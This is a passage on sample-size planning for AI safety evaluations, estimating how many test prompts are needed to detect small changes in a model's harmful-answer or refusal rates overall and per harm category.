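If 4% of prompts newly draw a harmful answer and 1% no longer do, $d$ is 0.05 and the test needs about 436 prompts. If the two models' failures are unrelated, $d$ is 0.05 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.95, or 0.122, and the test needs about 1,063. The tester can't know $d$ in advance, so it is sensible to plan for 1,100 prompts. Detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 87% could take about 1,800, because rates closer to 50% vary more by chance.

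These numbers are for a single overall rate. Detecting a three-point change separately in each of 11 categories of harm, like those in OpenAI's test, could take around 12,000 prompts. A developer who can't run that many could pick a few categories in advance, such as self-harm and violent crime, and test those in full.
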